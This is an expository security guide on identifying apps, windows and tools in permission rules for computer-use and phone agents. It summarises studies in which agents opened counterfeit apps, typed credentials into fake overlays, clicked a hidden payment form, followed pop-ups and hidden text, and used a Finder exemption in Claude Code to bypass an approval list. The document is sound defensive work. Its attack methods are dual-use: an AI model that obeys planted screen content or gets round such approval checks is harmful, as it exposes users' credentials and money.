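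When two Mac programs claim the same bundle identifier, their code signatures can show which is genuine. A signature contains a designated requirement, which Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* defines as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code the system has seen before. For Apple Mail, the requirement might be that Apple signed the program and that its identifier is com.apple.Mail. A new version of Mail still meets this requirement, even if Apple has rewritten every line. An impostor fails it because it can copy the identifier but cannot sign as Apple. Other developers' certificates carry a Team ID, a code that Apple assigns to each developer. A good Mac rule therefore names both the bundle identifier and the Team ID.

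Checking that an app has a valid signature isn't enough. Apple's *TN3161*, a technical note on certificates, cautions that passing Apple's verification tool means only that the code is internally consistent, which includes meeting its own designated requirement. Anyone with an Apple developer account can sign a fake LedgerDesk that passes, so a policy that accepts any valid signature would accept the fake.

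macOS also checks different things at different times. Gatekeeper, the part that screens downloaded software, checks an app's signature before its first launch. The keychain, which stores passwords, compares an app with the designated requirement of the app that created each item. Apple's 2016 guide notes that most such decisions happen at a single moment, so Gatekeeper does not evaluate code that somebody injects into a program that is already running.

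MSIX, the newer Windows package format, gives applications a strong identifier. Each package declares a name and a publisher, and Microsoft says that Windows treats a signed package as invalid unless the declared publisher exactly matches the one in the signing certificate. Windows combines the name and publisher into a package family name. Microsoft's *Package identity overview* gives the example of Microsoft.Windows.Photos_8wekyb3d8bbwe for the Photos app. An outsider can easily copy the part before the underscore, but the part after it represents the publisher, and using it would require a certificate in Microsoft's name that the computer trusts.

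The identity also stays with the program while it runs. Windows records it in the security token of the running process, where other software can read it but only Windows can write it (Microsoft, 2026). Before clicking on a program, an agent's software can therefore get the package's identity from Windows instead of relying on the program itself. Many Windows programs still install without a package and have no such identity. For those, the best available identifier is the signature on the program file, if there is one.

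Android rejects unsigned apps, according to the Android Open Source Project. It also allows only one app with a given application ID on a device at a time. Google's *How app updates work* says that Android accepts an update only if it has the same signing certificate as the installed app or includes proof that the developer has moved to a new key. Someone who copies WhatsApp's application ID therefore can't replace an installed copy of WhatsApp with a fake update.

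On a phone without WhatsApp, there is no earlier certificate to compare. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026) points out that an attacker can then get a fake app with the same package name onto the phone from outside the official store. It cites real campaigns that used lookalike websites to do this with Telegram and WhatsApp. The paper is about apps that need to identify other apps calling them, and its remedy is to compare the caller's certificate with one on record. However, *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) found that an attacker who obtains a developer's signing key and its passwords can produce forged apps that pass every Android signature check.

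### Agents that opened counterfeit apps

Two studies of phone agents show what happens when the agent's software skips these checks. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine Android agents: five research frameworks and four commercial products that the paper does not name. In one test, they installed fake versions of ten well-known apps, including WeChat, Telegram and the phone's Settings. The fakes copied the names and icons but had different package names. Three of the research frameworks opened the fake all ten times, while the commercial agents never did.

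When Wu and colleagues forged the package names instead, the results were reversed. All four commercial agents opened the fake apps, and the three frameworks did not. Neither test applied to the other two frameworks. The commercial agents had Android start a package by name without verifying who had signed it. The frameworks looked for an icon on the screen, so the forged names did not affect them.

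Forging a package name is harder than copying an app's icon and name, which only requires the user to install one more app. Android allows only one installed app per package name, so the researchers had to replace the genuine apps before the test. An attacker would have to persuade the user to uninstall WeChat, or find a phone that never had it.

In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a newer and more powerful product, Doubao Mobile Assistant. This phone agent from ByteDance is built into the operating system and can capture the screen and generate taps in any app. When a user asked it to open WeChat or Gmail, it opened a counterfeit. Zou and colleagues conclude that this happened because the agent relied on icons, on-screen text, package names and links without checking the app's signature. They present the result as a case study and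 give no success rate, so the result shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. They say they chose Doubao for its capabilities, not because it is unusually insecure.

A forged name or icon misleads the agent when it chooses and launches an app, and *MobileProbe* (2026) describes the forgery's influence as limited to that stage. The launch is therefore a good point to check the app's signature. But once a counterfeit is open, the agent may type a password or a private message into it, and Zou and colleagues list stolen credentials among the likely results.

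### Aura's identity cards

Zou and colleagues propose Aura, an operating system design in which agents would no longer work through the screen. A System Agent interprets the user's request and passes each part to an App Agent, which works inside one app. All messages between them go through an Agent Kernel, a protected part of the operating system.

Every agent in Aura has an Agent Identity Card, which a registry run by phone makers and operating system vendors signs:

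card = Sign_registry(identifier ∥ public key ∥ permission limit)

The symbol ∥ means the items are joined end to end before the registry signs them. The identifier stands for a combination of developer, app and user account, and covers the app's code signature. The permission limit lists every permission and web domain the agent may ever request.

The phone creates the agent's keys in a protected area of its hardware when the user installs the app or first logs in, and the private key never leaves that area. Before signing the card, the registry checks that the permissions make sense for the app and would refuse, for example, a calculator that requested camera access. The kernel then ties the card to the installed app's signature and to the user ID that Android assigns to the app. Whenever the agent makes a request, the kernel looks up which process is calling instead of relying on the identity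 the process reports. A counterfeit WeChat could copy the icon and the package name, but it would not have the signature tied to the real card.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents.

| Result | Doubao, standard | Doubao, Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed, out of 35 | 26 (74.3%) | 27 (77.1%) | 33 (94.3%) |
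| High-risk tasks in which the agent did the harmful thing, out of 45 | 19 (42.2%) | 18 (40.0%) | 2 (4.4%) |
| Average time per task | about 441 seconds | about 513 seconds | about 69 seconds |

The paper gives Doubao's attack success rate as about 40% in the abstract but over 50% in the introduction. The counts in the results support the lower figure.

These numbers provide very little evidence about identity cards, because none of the high-risk categories covers counterfeit apps. Ten of the 45 tasks tested prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. The other 35 concerned private information, offensive content, bias and ethics, where success depends mostly on whether the agent recognises a harmful request. Aura also ran on a simulated phone with mock versions of the apps' interfaces, and with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. Some of its advantage may come from the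 model, and most of the time saved comes from not having to read screenshots.

Aura would also need app developers to build App Agents and join the registry, which could take years. An agent on an ordinary phone could get much of the protection against counterfeit apps by comparing an app's certificate with a known one before opening it. Android has had a function for this comparison since version 9.

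### A replaced app that keeps its name

A Mac app that was genuine when the user installed it may not stay genuine. Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (July 2026) shows that a malicious program can replace another app's main executable, the file that runs when the app opens. macOS then launches the altered app without a warning. Mysk reproduced this on macOS 26.0.0 to 26.5.2 and on the first four test versions of macOS 27.

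The attack has three conditions. The attacker must already be running a program on the Mac under the user's account. The target must have come from the web, because apps from the Mac App Store belong to the system, not the user. The user must also have opened the target at least once, since Gatekeeper rejects an app altered before its first launch. Mysk demonstrated the attack with the messaging app Signal but says Signal is not at fault. It says other affected apps include Slack, Brave and Visual Studio Code.

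The replacement does not get the permissions the user gave the original. If it tries to read the Desktop folder or Signal's entry in the keychain, macOS asks the user again. But the prompt shows Signal's name and icon, so a user who trusts Signal has good reason to agree.

Apple concluded that this was not a security issue and closed the report on 14 July. It reasoned that the attacker must already be running code as the user, that the replacement inherits no permissions, and that persuading someone to approve a prompt is social engineering. It also said that Gatekeeper is meant to check downloaded apps before their first launch, not to protect files the user owns. (Apple did fix an earlier flaw in its permission prompts, CVE-2025-31250.) Mysk agrees that nothing bypassed Gatekeeper or the permission system, but argues that macOS should check altered apps again and that prompts should show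 the developer or Team ID of the requesting program.

Apple has a point, since malware running under the user's account can already do a lot of harm, but an agent gives it more to steal. If the expense assistant typed an employee's bank details into an attacker's replacement for LedgerDesk, the attacker would get them. A rule that checked LedgerDesk's path would accept the replacement, which sits in the same place. A rule that checked the bundle identifier probably would too, because the attack leaves the rest of the app unchanged. A rule that checked the running program for LedgerDesk's Team ID should refuse it, because the replacement lacks the original developer's signature.

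### The Finder exemption in Claude Code

In August 2026, the security company CodeAnt AI disclosed a flaw in Claude Code that a stronger identifier would not have prevented. The software let Claude use Finder without any approval, even though it attached a warning to approving Finder.

Jha found the exemption in two checks in version 2.1.218. One identified the application under the pointer before a click, and the other identified the frontmost application before any keyboard or mouse action. Both allowed the action if the application was Finder, and otherwise compared the application with the approval list.

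To show that the approval list otherwise worked, CodeAnt ran a controlled test that varied only the application receiving the action. Claude Code allowed actions in a harmless test application that the user had approved and blocked them in a second one that the user hadn't. But it allowed them in Finder, which the user hadn't approved either. CodeAnt then used Finder to get Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, to run a harmless file. At the end, the approval list still contained only the first test application.

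Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or "high". CodeAnt reported it on 24 July, and Anthropic released the fix in version 2.1.243 on 25 August. When CodeAnt repeated the test on that version, Claude Code refused the first click and asked for approval to use Finder.

An attacker could have exploited this flaw only if the user had turned on computer use and approved at least one application, and if something had steered Claude towards Finder. Jha suggests that hostile text in a code repository or on a web page could do the steering, but the published test covers only the permission check.

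The fault in this case was the exemption for Finder, not a forged identifier. com.apple.finder belonged to the real Finder and Apple's signature on it was valid, so even the strictest signature check would have passed. Jha points out that the exemption could have looked harmless, since Finder also draws the Mac's desktop and a click on an empty part of the desktop counts as a click on Finder. But an exemption for that one click also covered Finder's windows, its keyboard shortcuts and its ability to open files in other programs.

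Jha recommends keeping any exception for the bare desktop narrow and checking the receiving application again after every change of focus. When an agent sends a batch of actions, the software should stop as soon as an unapproved application would receive one. Anyone evaluating a product should ask the vendor which applications are exempt from the list, then test whether the agent can use the file manager, the terminal, the system settings and the search bar without approval.

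### Choosing what to compare

The table compares the names a rule can use. It assumes that the software makes an exact comparison and has no exemptions.

| What the rule compares | What an impostor needs | What happens when the app updates | Whether it works for unsigned apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name or icon | A copy of the name or picture | The rule usually keeps working | Yes |
| Process name | A program file with the same name | The rule usually keeps working | Yes |
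| File path | Permission to write to that location | The rule works until the app moves | Yes |
| Bundle identifier or package name | An app that declares the same identifier, and on Android a phone without the real app | The rule usually keeps working | Yes, except on Android, which rejects unsigned apps |
| Publisher's signature and product | The publisher's signing key, or a certificate issued by mistake | The rule works until the publisher changes its certificate name or the product's name | No |
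| Hash of the exact file | In practice, the genuine file | The rule stops working with every new version | Yes |

AppLocker, a Windows feature that controls which programs may run, lets administrators write rules that identify a program by its publisher, path or hash. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* recommends a publisher rule for any file its publisher has signed. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* calls publisher rules more secure than path rules and easier to maintain than hash rules.

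A publisher rule can still be too broad, because one that names only the publisher covers everything that company signs. A rule for anything signed by Microsoft would let an agent use Edge, but also PowerShell, which runs commands. AppLocker lets administrators narrow the rule by product name, file name and version. A minimum version is worth setting because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Requiring an exact version is usually a mistake, since the next update will break the rule.

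Signature rules take some work to maintain. A company may have to change its rule if another firm buys the app's developer and starts signing with its own certificate. Google notes that an Android developer may sign the same app with different keys for different app stores, so a company whose staff use two stores may need to list two certificates. These changes are infrequent, but when one happens, the agent stops working until an administrator checks it. Administrators under pressure may be tempted to go back to identifying the app by name.

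Unsigned programs are more of a problem, and they are common among older business software and in-house tools. Microsoft lets administrators sign the program with the company's own certificate, use a hash rule or use a path rule. A hash identifies one exact file, and Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* says it is more secure than a path for unsigned files. However, someone has to enter a new hash after every update, including security updates. That is manageable for a program that changes once a year, but if a program changes every week, the company would do better to check where each release came from and then sign it itself. Macs have a close equivalent in the code directory hash, which, according to Apple's *TN3126*, uniquely identifies the code that the developer signed.

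The agent product may not offer a choice. Copilot Studio's allowlist takes a product name or a process name, and Claude Code compares bundle identifiers. A company can partly compensate by controlling which programs run on the machine. If AppLocker allows only programs from a few named publishers, a fake LedgerDesk cannot start, and far fewer impostors can get past the agent's weak process-name rule. Running the agent under an account that cannot install software helps in the same way.

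Blocklists need more caution than allowlists because an impostor can get past a blocklist with any name that isn't on it, whereas getting past an allowlist requires copying an allowed name. If a company blocks its banking application by process name, a renamed copy isn't blocked. Denying everything that isn't on an allowlist avoids this problem.

### The expense assistant's application rule

Suppose that LedgerDesk's developer signs both the Windows and the Mac versions. The company could replace its process-name rule with this one:

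2. Outside the browser, the agent may click and type only in LedgerDesk. On Windows, the agent's software recognises it by the publisher and product name in its signature, and on a Mac by its bundle identifier and its developer's Team ID. The software checks the running program under the pointer before each click and the one in front before each keystroke. No other program is exempt, including the file manager and the desktop. If the software cannot identify the program or verify its signature, it refuses the action.

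The rule refers to the running program because either that program or its file on the disk may have changed since the program started. Under the rule, if the agent clicks a link in LedgerDesk that opens an email program, the email program may appear on the screen, but the agent cannot type in it.

The company should test the rule on ordinary tasks before relying on it, particularly tasks that use the windows for opening and saving files. LedgerDesk may use the operating system's windows for these, in which case the check could identify a different program and refuse the click. An administrator might then exempt the system's file windows altogether, which would repeat the mistake with Finder. Having employees open the file themselves would be safer. Because the agent uses LedgerDesk only to compare totals, the company could also let it view and scroll but not type.

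An outsider could abuse this rule only with the developer's signing key or a way to run code inside the genuine LedgerDesk. But a supplier's text could still reach the agent through the genuine program, as it could on the claims portal.

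## Rules that depend on what the screen shows

If the title of the front window contains "Expense claim", the expense assistant may press "Submit" without asking. The company could fix its website and application rules by switching to a stronger identifier for the same website or application. Windows don't have signed names, so this rule needs a different kind of check.

### Who writes a window title

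A program sets the titles of its own windows, by calling SetWindowText on Windows or setting the window's "title" property on a Mac. It can use any text and change it at any time, and the operating system doesn't verify the text. Web pages also set their own titles, using HTML's title element. Browsers usually copy this title into the window's title, and a script can change it after the page has loaded.

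A title is therefore self-declared if software reads it from the operating system, and shown if the model reads it from a screenshot. If ordinary code reads the title, the model can't misread it, but the text still comes from whoever wrote the page.

An outsider may be able to trigger such a rule without a website, because many email programs put the subject of an open message in the window title. A supplier who sends an email with the subject "Expense claim 1182" could make the expense assistant's rule match the window showing that email. Many editors and PDF viewers put the document's name in the title, so an employee could accidentally cause a match by opening a file called "Expense claim policy". Requiring the exact title would prevent accidental matches, but anyone who has seen the portal's title can copy it.

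None of the permission settings described above for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot Studio uses window titles, but other products may. Scripting tools such as AutoHotkey have long found windows by their titles, so a company that builds its own automation could easily have an agent identify windows the same way.

### Clicks that land on something else

Even in the right window, a click on what looks like a button may land on something else. Deliberately causing this is called clickjacking, or UI redressing.

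Clickjacking became widely known in September 2008, when Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman cancelled a talk about it. *Clickjacking Browser Attack Details Emerge* (Hines, 2008) reported that they withdrew the talk from a New York security conference at the request of vendors including Adobe. In an interview that October, *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (CGISecurity, 2008), Grossman said that one of their demonstrations exploited a previously unknown flaw in an Adobe product. The two had found the technique about a year and a half earlier, and had since heard that browser makers had known about it since 2002. Grossman thought ordinary users would find an attack very hard to detect, and said that using a keyboard instead of a mouse would not protect them.

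The security researcher Michal Zalewski described the basic method on a web standards mailing list in the same year. A page can display another site in a frame, cover everything except one button, and surround that button with misleading text. The button is real and the user may be logged in to its site, so the site receives what looks like an ordinary click. Zalewski argued that browsers gave websites no adequate defence.

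Browser makers responded by letting a site block other sites from displaying its pages in a frame, which stops the basic attack. This setting can't protect a button that other sites are supposed to display, such as Facebook's Like button, or stop attacks that use separate pop-up windows.

In 2012, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Clickjacking*, measured how well such attacks worked on 2,064 people recruited online. All the attacks were simulated:

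- A fake mouse pointer led 31 of 72 people (43%) to click a button granting access to their webcam, when most of them were probably trying to skip an advertisement.
- A permission window that appeared between the two clicks of a double-click led 43 of 90 people (47%) to grant access to their Google data.
- A fast clicking game led 83 of 84 people (98%) to click a Facebook Like button.

The last figure is weak evidence about clickjacking itself, because the game also worked on 98% of people when the Like button appeared in plain view as the next target. The researchers suspected that such a game could train people to ignore what a button normally means, but many participants appeared to notice the Like button before deciding to click it.

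Huang and colleagues also built a defence called InContext. A website marks a button as sensitive, and the browser compares the button as it appears on screen with the same button drawn on its own. If the two images differ, something is covering or altering the button, and the browser cancels the click. The comparison took about 31 milliseconds at most. They also tested making the permission window ignore clicks for its first half second, and only 1 of 89 people then fell for the double-click attack.

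### Defences that assume a human viewer

Some of these defences work for anyone who clicks, while others depend on human eyesight and reaction times.

| Defence | How it protects a person | Whether it protects an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Framing restriction | The browser refuses to display the page inside another site | Yes, if the agent uses a browser that obeys the restriction |
| Visibility check | The browser cancels a click on a covered or transparent button | Partly, because a fully visible button can appear after the agent's last screenshot |
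| Delay before a button works | The person has time to notice the button | Very little, because the delay may end before the agent clicks |
| Freezing or dimming the rest of the screen | The person notices the real pointer and the real button | Very little, unless the agent takes another screenshot before clicking |
| Confirmation prompt | The person gets a second chance to notice the mistake | Only if the agent cannot answer the prompt itself |

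The delay shows the difference most clearly. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so half a second gives them a fair chance. An agent works from a still image and may take several seconds to choose its next click. If a permission window appears just after the screenshot, the half second will be over long before the click arrives, and the agent will never have seen the window. A delay designed for agents would have to count from the agent's last screenshot. More simply, the agent's software could refuse a click if the area around the target has changed since that screenshot. (A fake mouse pointer, on the other hand, is probably less of a problem for an agent that clicks by coordinates.)

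Clickjacking also happens on phones. Android lets an app draw over other apps, for example to show floating chat bubbles, if the user grants it a special permission. Malicious apps have used these overlays to disguise permission buttons and imitate login screens. Android apps can refuse taps that arrive while another window covers them, and recent versions of Android block some of these taps automatically. But these protections only apply to taps, so they don't stop an overlay that lets every tap through and displays text for an agent to read.

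### One click on OpenAI's Operator

Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried clickjacking on Operator in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025). They made a mock blog and lined up its "Enter the blog" button with a hidden payment form from another site. When a user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, Operator clicked the button. That single click submitted a simulated payment under the user's login, without a request for confirmation.

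OpenAI has since added mitigations. Jones and colleagues give no success rate, so their result shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked. They say other agents they tested behaved similarly, but do not name them.

They attribute the failure partly to the check-to-use gap. This doesn't quite fit their own description, in which the form was already lined up with the button when Operator looked at the page, so a newer screenshot would have shown the same harmless button. Operator needed to know that the click would go to a frame from a different site, which no screenshot shows. The expense assistant's new website rule would refuse this click, because it checks the origin of the frame under the pointer.

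Jones and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which software confirms at the moment of the click that the visible button matches the element underneath. They also recommend that the user log in again before a payment, so that a mistaken click alone cannot complete it.

### Pop-ups and warnings

An attacker doesn't have to hide anything if the agent will follow any on-screen instruction to click. Zhang, Yu and Yang (*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, 2025) tested this with pop-ups that an experienced user would probably recognise and ignore. Agents based on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked on easy tasks in two simulated environments. On average, they clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared.

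That figure is now mostly of historical interest, and the standard test favored the attacker because its pop-ups contained a summary of the user's actual request, which a stranger's advertisement normally wouldn't have. When the researchers instead had a model guess the request from the screen, the attack success rate fell by 61% on average. Agents almost never clicked blank pop-ups, so they were responding to the words rather than the box.

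Zhang, Yu and Yang added a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task, telling the model to ignore pop-ups. This made almost no difference to the attack success rate, but a more specific warning reduced it by about a quarter.

Repeating the warning at every step worked much better. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo then clicked a pop-up in only 5.9% of steps. But each task has many steps, and the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, which rose to 44% after a small change to the pop-up's wording. For an agent that can make payments, the share of tasks matters more than the share of steps, because one click may be enough to cause harm.

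An agent also can't ignore every pop-up, because many websites won't work until the visitor answers a cookie notice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) exploited this with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so the attacker needed only an advertising slot. An agent with system-level defences looked for a cookie notice, found the fake one, and ended up on a page that the attacker controlled.

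Agents sometimes click on a pop-up only to clear the screen. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) accounts for this by giving each pop-up one button that accepts its misleading claim and another that rejects it. Both buttons close the pop-up, but the paper counts an attack as successful only if the agent clicks the button that accepts the claim.

Defences have improved against crude pop-ups, but less so against other misleading pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested several defences on pop-ups from an older test set, VPI-Bench, and on its own attack pages. The defences suppressed the pop-ups more effectively. With two of the defences, the new pages still compromised the agent about 92% of the time. The pop-up comparison used an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, so the strongest commercial agents may well do better.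 They can still be visually distracted, though. In one example from *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked near a decoy icon that the researchers had added to a screenshot, instead of on the control it was looking for.

### An independent check of each click

A model can click the wrong thing because somebody fooled it or because it misjudged a position on the screen. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats both as one security problem, adapting Hardy's term "confused deputy". It defines a visual confused deputy event as one in which the model intends to click one element but its coordinates belong to another. This can happen because the model misread the screen, something altered the screenshot, or the screen changed before the click.

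Researchers demonstrated the second cause by swapping the images of two buttons in a screenshot of a security dashboard. The model tried to acknowledge an alert but opened a dialog for resetting credentials instead. This attack requires control of the agent's software, which a supplier with an email account doesn't have. The other two causes don't require that control, and one of them, misreading the screen, can happen without an attacker.

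Asking the model to double-check its click doesn't help much, because it would rely on the same mistaken view of the screen. Liu and colleagues therefore put the check outside the agent. Before each click, a separate program does two things:

1. It cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with stored images of permitted and restricted buttons.
2. It compares the model's stated reason for the click with stored examples of permitted and forbidden reasons.

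In the basic version, the program blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. The variant that did best on real screenshots relies mainly on the image comparison and lets the text comparison add further blocks. The researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each of 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, making 1,040 cases. The check was right in 87.8% of them, missing 12.6% of the wrong clicks and blocking 11.2% of the correct ones.

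Those error rates are too high for the check to decide alone. If the errors were independent, a task with 20 correct clicks would have about a 91% chance of at least one mistaken block, and employees would soon want to switch the check off. The wrong clicks in this test were also simulated grounding errors, whereas an attacker would choose the case deliberately. But the check takes only about 14 milliseconds per click, so it could serve as an extra reason to stop before a few dangerous actions.

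It also has a weakness that matters for the expense assistant. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", which look the same whether the action is safe or dangerous, the image comparison missed every dangerous click. The text comparison caught them all, because the reasons given for those clicks openly mentioned things like stolen keys. A model that an outsider has fooled would more likely give an innocent reason. Zhang, Yu and Yang found cases in which the agent clicked as the pop-up instructed but never mentioned the pop-up in its written reasoning. "Submit" is also a plain button, and the stated reason for clicking it would be "submitting the expense claim" on both a forged form and the real one.

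### What phone agents see and their users miss

People watching an agent work can catch some mistakes, but only if they see what it sees. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on five open-source Android agent frameworks in which a computer controls the phone through a debugging connection. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven. The attacks ranged from planting instructions and stealing passwords to running commands on the connected computer.

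All seven attacks assume that the user has installed a malicious app. Two also need permission to draw over other apps, two need access to Android's accessibility service, and one needs access to shared storage. One needs no permission, and the requirements of the last depend on how the attacker delivers it. An attacker with an app on the device has much more access than somebody who can only publish a web page, although people install untrustworthy apps fairly often.

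In one attack, the malicious app waited for the real WeChat to open and covered it with an imitation login screen. All five frameworks typed the user's credentials into the imitation in all 20 trials. Checking WeChat's signature at launch wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent did open the genuine app. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest checking before and after each action that the foreground app is the expected one. That should expose the imitation, which runs as a separate app, but it could miss an overlay drawn on top while the genuine app stays in the foreground. They note that Android gives such agents no trusted mark that distinguishes a genuine system dialog from an imitation. A related attack, action rebinding, redirects an action that the agent chose for one app to another app.

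Another attack used text so faint that people cannot see it. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read text of 2% to 20% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials at each level. The test did not measure whether the models would obey the text, and a well-trained model may read a hidden instruction and ignore it.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, did measure what agents then do. They altered 13 Android apps before installation, adding misleading cues and a harmless decoy button. For agents that read the screen as an image, they used faint text and the area beneath the phone's front camera, which appears in screenshots but which the user can't see properly. For agents that read a text description of the screen, they altered the accessibility data, the labels an app supplies so that screen readers can describe it to blind users.

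Across 546 tasks, five frameworks and three models, the agents chose the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of cases on average. The attacker did not need to know what the user would ask for, but did need to get the altered app onto the phone. An attacker who can do that can already do whatever the app's own permissions allow. The decoy also gives the attacker influence over an agent that may be able to use the user's other apps, though the study measured only clicks on the decoy.

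Two results count against the obvious remedies of more reasoning and more views of the screen. More reasoning made one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, easier to mislead. On tasks that the apps supported, the decoy attracted it in 43.3% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 79.1% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning may give the model more chances to treat the planted text as evidence. Combining screenshots with text did not protect agents either, since the attacker had written both. M3A, a framework that uses both, chose the decoy in 75% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task.

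A policy that relies on the user to watch the agent gives little protection against this kind of attack. None of the 195 participants noticed the faint text on their own. Of these, 186 looked at a screenshot and the rest used the app on their own phones. Even after the researchers told the screenshot group where to look, 37.1% couldn't see it.

These frameworks are research software, and many of the tests used small or older models such as GPT-4o, so the rates may be lower for current commercial agents. The mismatch between the screenshot and what a person can see would remain, because it comes from the screen and the human eye, not the model.

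### Screenshots, page structure and accessibility data

Software that checks an agent's clicks can use the same kinds of information as the agent. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on the safety of these agents, lists screenshots and HTML elements among the agents' inputs. HTML gives the structure of a web page, including its frames, forms and buttons. Accessibility data gives a similar outline for applications, and browsers also produce it for web pages.

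None of these is best for everything. *SusBench* (2025) placed manipulative designs on real websites and compared people with several agents. Agents that received screenshots with boxes around the page's buttons were much better at closing pop-up advertisements than people or agents with plain screenshots, because the boxes revealed close buttons that were hard to see. But the agents with plain screenshots more often avoided advertisements disguised as ordinary content, by a margin of almost 40% over two of the agents with marked screenshots.

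Who can alter the information matters more for a permission check. The last row of the table adds a source that agents seldom rely on but their software can usually consult.

| Source | Who writes it | Who else can alter it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Every program and page visible on the screen | Advertisers, people who post or send messages, and apps that can draw overlays | Who owns each element, and anything transparent or covered |
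| Page structure | The website | Suppliers whose scripts the site runs, browser extensions, and people who post text on the site | Other windows that may cover the page |
| Accessibility data | The application's developer, or the browser on the basis of the page | For a web page, anyone who can alter its structure | Controls that the developer did not label, and whether the labels are true |
| Browser and system records, such as a frame's origin or a program's signature | The browser or the operating system | Malware that controls the browser or the system | What the text on the page means, and whether it is true |

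An outsider can write to any of the first three without breaking into anything, by buying an advertisement, posting a comment or publishing an app. Comparing the three can still reveal a button that is in the page structure but invisible on the screen. The software should stop if they disagree, but agreement proves little when the same person could have written all three, as in the altered phone apps.

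Only the records in the last row are strong enough to be a basis for granting permission. The others can help to find the right button or give a reason to refuse.

### The expense assistant's submission rule

The company could replace its window-title rule with this one:

3. The agent may submit a claim without asking only if the browser reports that the click or keystroke will go to the submit button of the claim form at exactly HTTPS, claims.example.com, port 443. Immediately before the action, the agent's software also checks that the button is fully visible and that the form has not changed since the screenshot on which the model based its decision. If any check fails, or the software cannot perform it, the agent asks the employee. Window titles, logos and other text on the screen never count in favour of permission.

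The company runs the portal, so its developers can give the submit button a fixed mark in the page structure for the agent's software to look for. This is safe only if suppliers cannot add their own buttons or code. The portal should therefore show their notes as plain text, preferably in the separate frame that the website rule recommends.

The rule mentions keystrokes because pressing Enter in a text field often submits a web form. A check for clicks on "Submit" alone would miss this. The software also has to compare only the form, not the whole screen, or a clock in the corner would cause an interruption every minute.

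The software can still use the title as a reason to stop the agent. If the front window's title doesn't contain "Expense claim" when the agent is about to submit, the agent is probably in the wrong window, and the software can pause it.

This rule would block a supplier's imitation form, a hidden form from another site and a window that appears at the last moment, but it does not verify the amount on the form. Some agent products may not let a company add such checks. In that case, the company should drop the exception and have an employee approve every submission.

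## Rules that name a tool or trust its description

The expense assistant's fourth rule lets it call the tool named receipt_lookup without asking, because the tool is described as read-only. The tool's operator writes both the name and the description. The company would do better to check which server the tool belongs to, since the agent's software can often verify that.

### What a server tells the agent

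A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can be a program on the user's machine or a service on the internet. When the agent's software requests a list of the server's tools, the server returns a definition of each one. According to the July 2026 version of the MCP specification, a definition contains a name and an input format, which lists the inputs the tool needs, such as a receipt number. It can also contain a description, a display title, icons, an output format and hints about the tool's behaviour.

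The software normally passes each tool's name, description and input format to the model, which uses them to decide which tool to call and what to send it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the description is free text that the protocol does not validate and that never reaches most monitoring systems. The input format can also contain free text, in its notes on each field.

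An outsider who runs a server, or takes one over, can misuse these definitions in four ways:

- giving a tool the same name as a trusted one, or a similar name
- making a false claim about the tool, for example that it only reads data
- hiding instructions to the model in the description
- changing the tool after somebody has approved it.

These attacks require someone to connect the server to the agent first, so an attacker can't carry them out just by sending an email. But people install MCP servers from public registries much as they install apps, and a shared settings file can add one for a whole team.

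### Two tools with one name

The specification recommends that tool names use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Software that enforces this will reject a name containing a Cyrillic letter. It will still accept receipts_lookup, or Receipt_Lookup, which is a different name because names are case-sensitive. An exact comparison can tell these names apart, but a model choosing from a long list might confuse them.

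Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, because the specification calls for unique names only within one server. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that the code editor Cursor puts the server's name before the tool's, that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops with an error, and that some other products keep only the tool whose server connected first. Spring, a Java framework, adds a counter to duplicate names. The counter makes every name unique but does not show who runs the tool, so a rule for the name without a counter would presumably apply to whichever server connected first.

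Adding a prefix for each server creates a namespace, so tools on different servers can share a name without confusion. The prefix must not come from the server. The specification warns that two servers can give themselves the same name, and says software should not rely on that name to distinguish their tools. A company should choose the prefix itself and tie it to the server's address.

A gateway is a checkpoint through which a company sends all its agents' requests. Starting with the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, requests sent over HTTP must include the tool's name in a header, according to the release post. A gateway can read this header without opening the rest of the message. If it checks only the header, it would let a call to receipt_lookup through to any server, so it should also check the destination.

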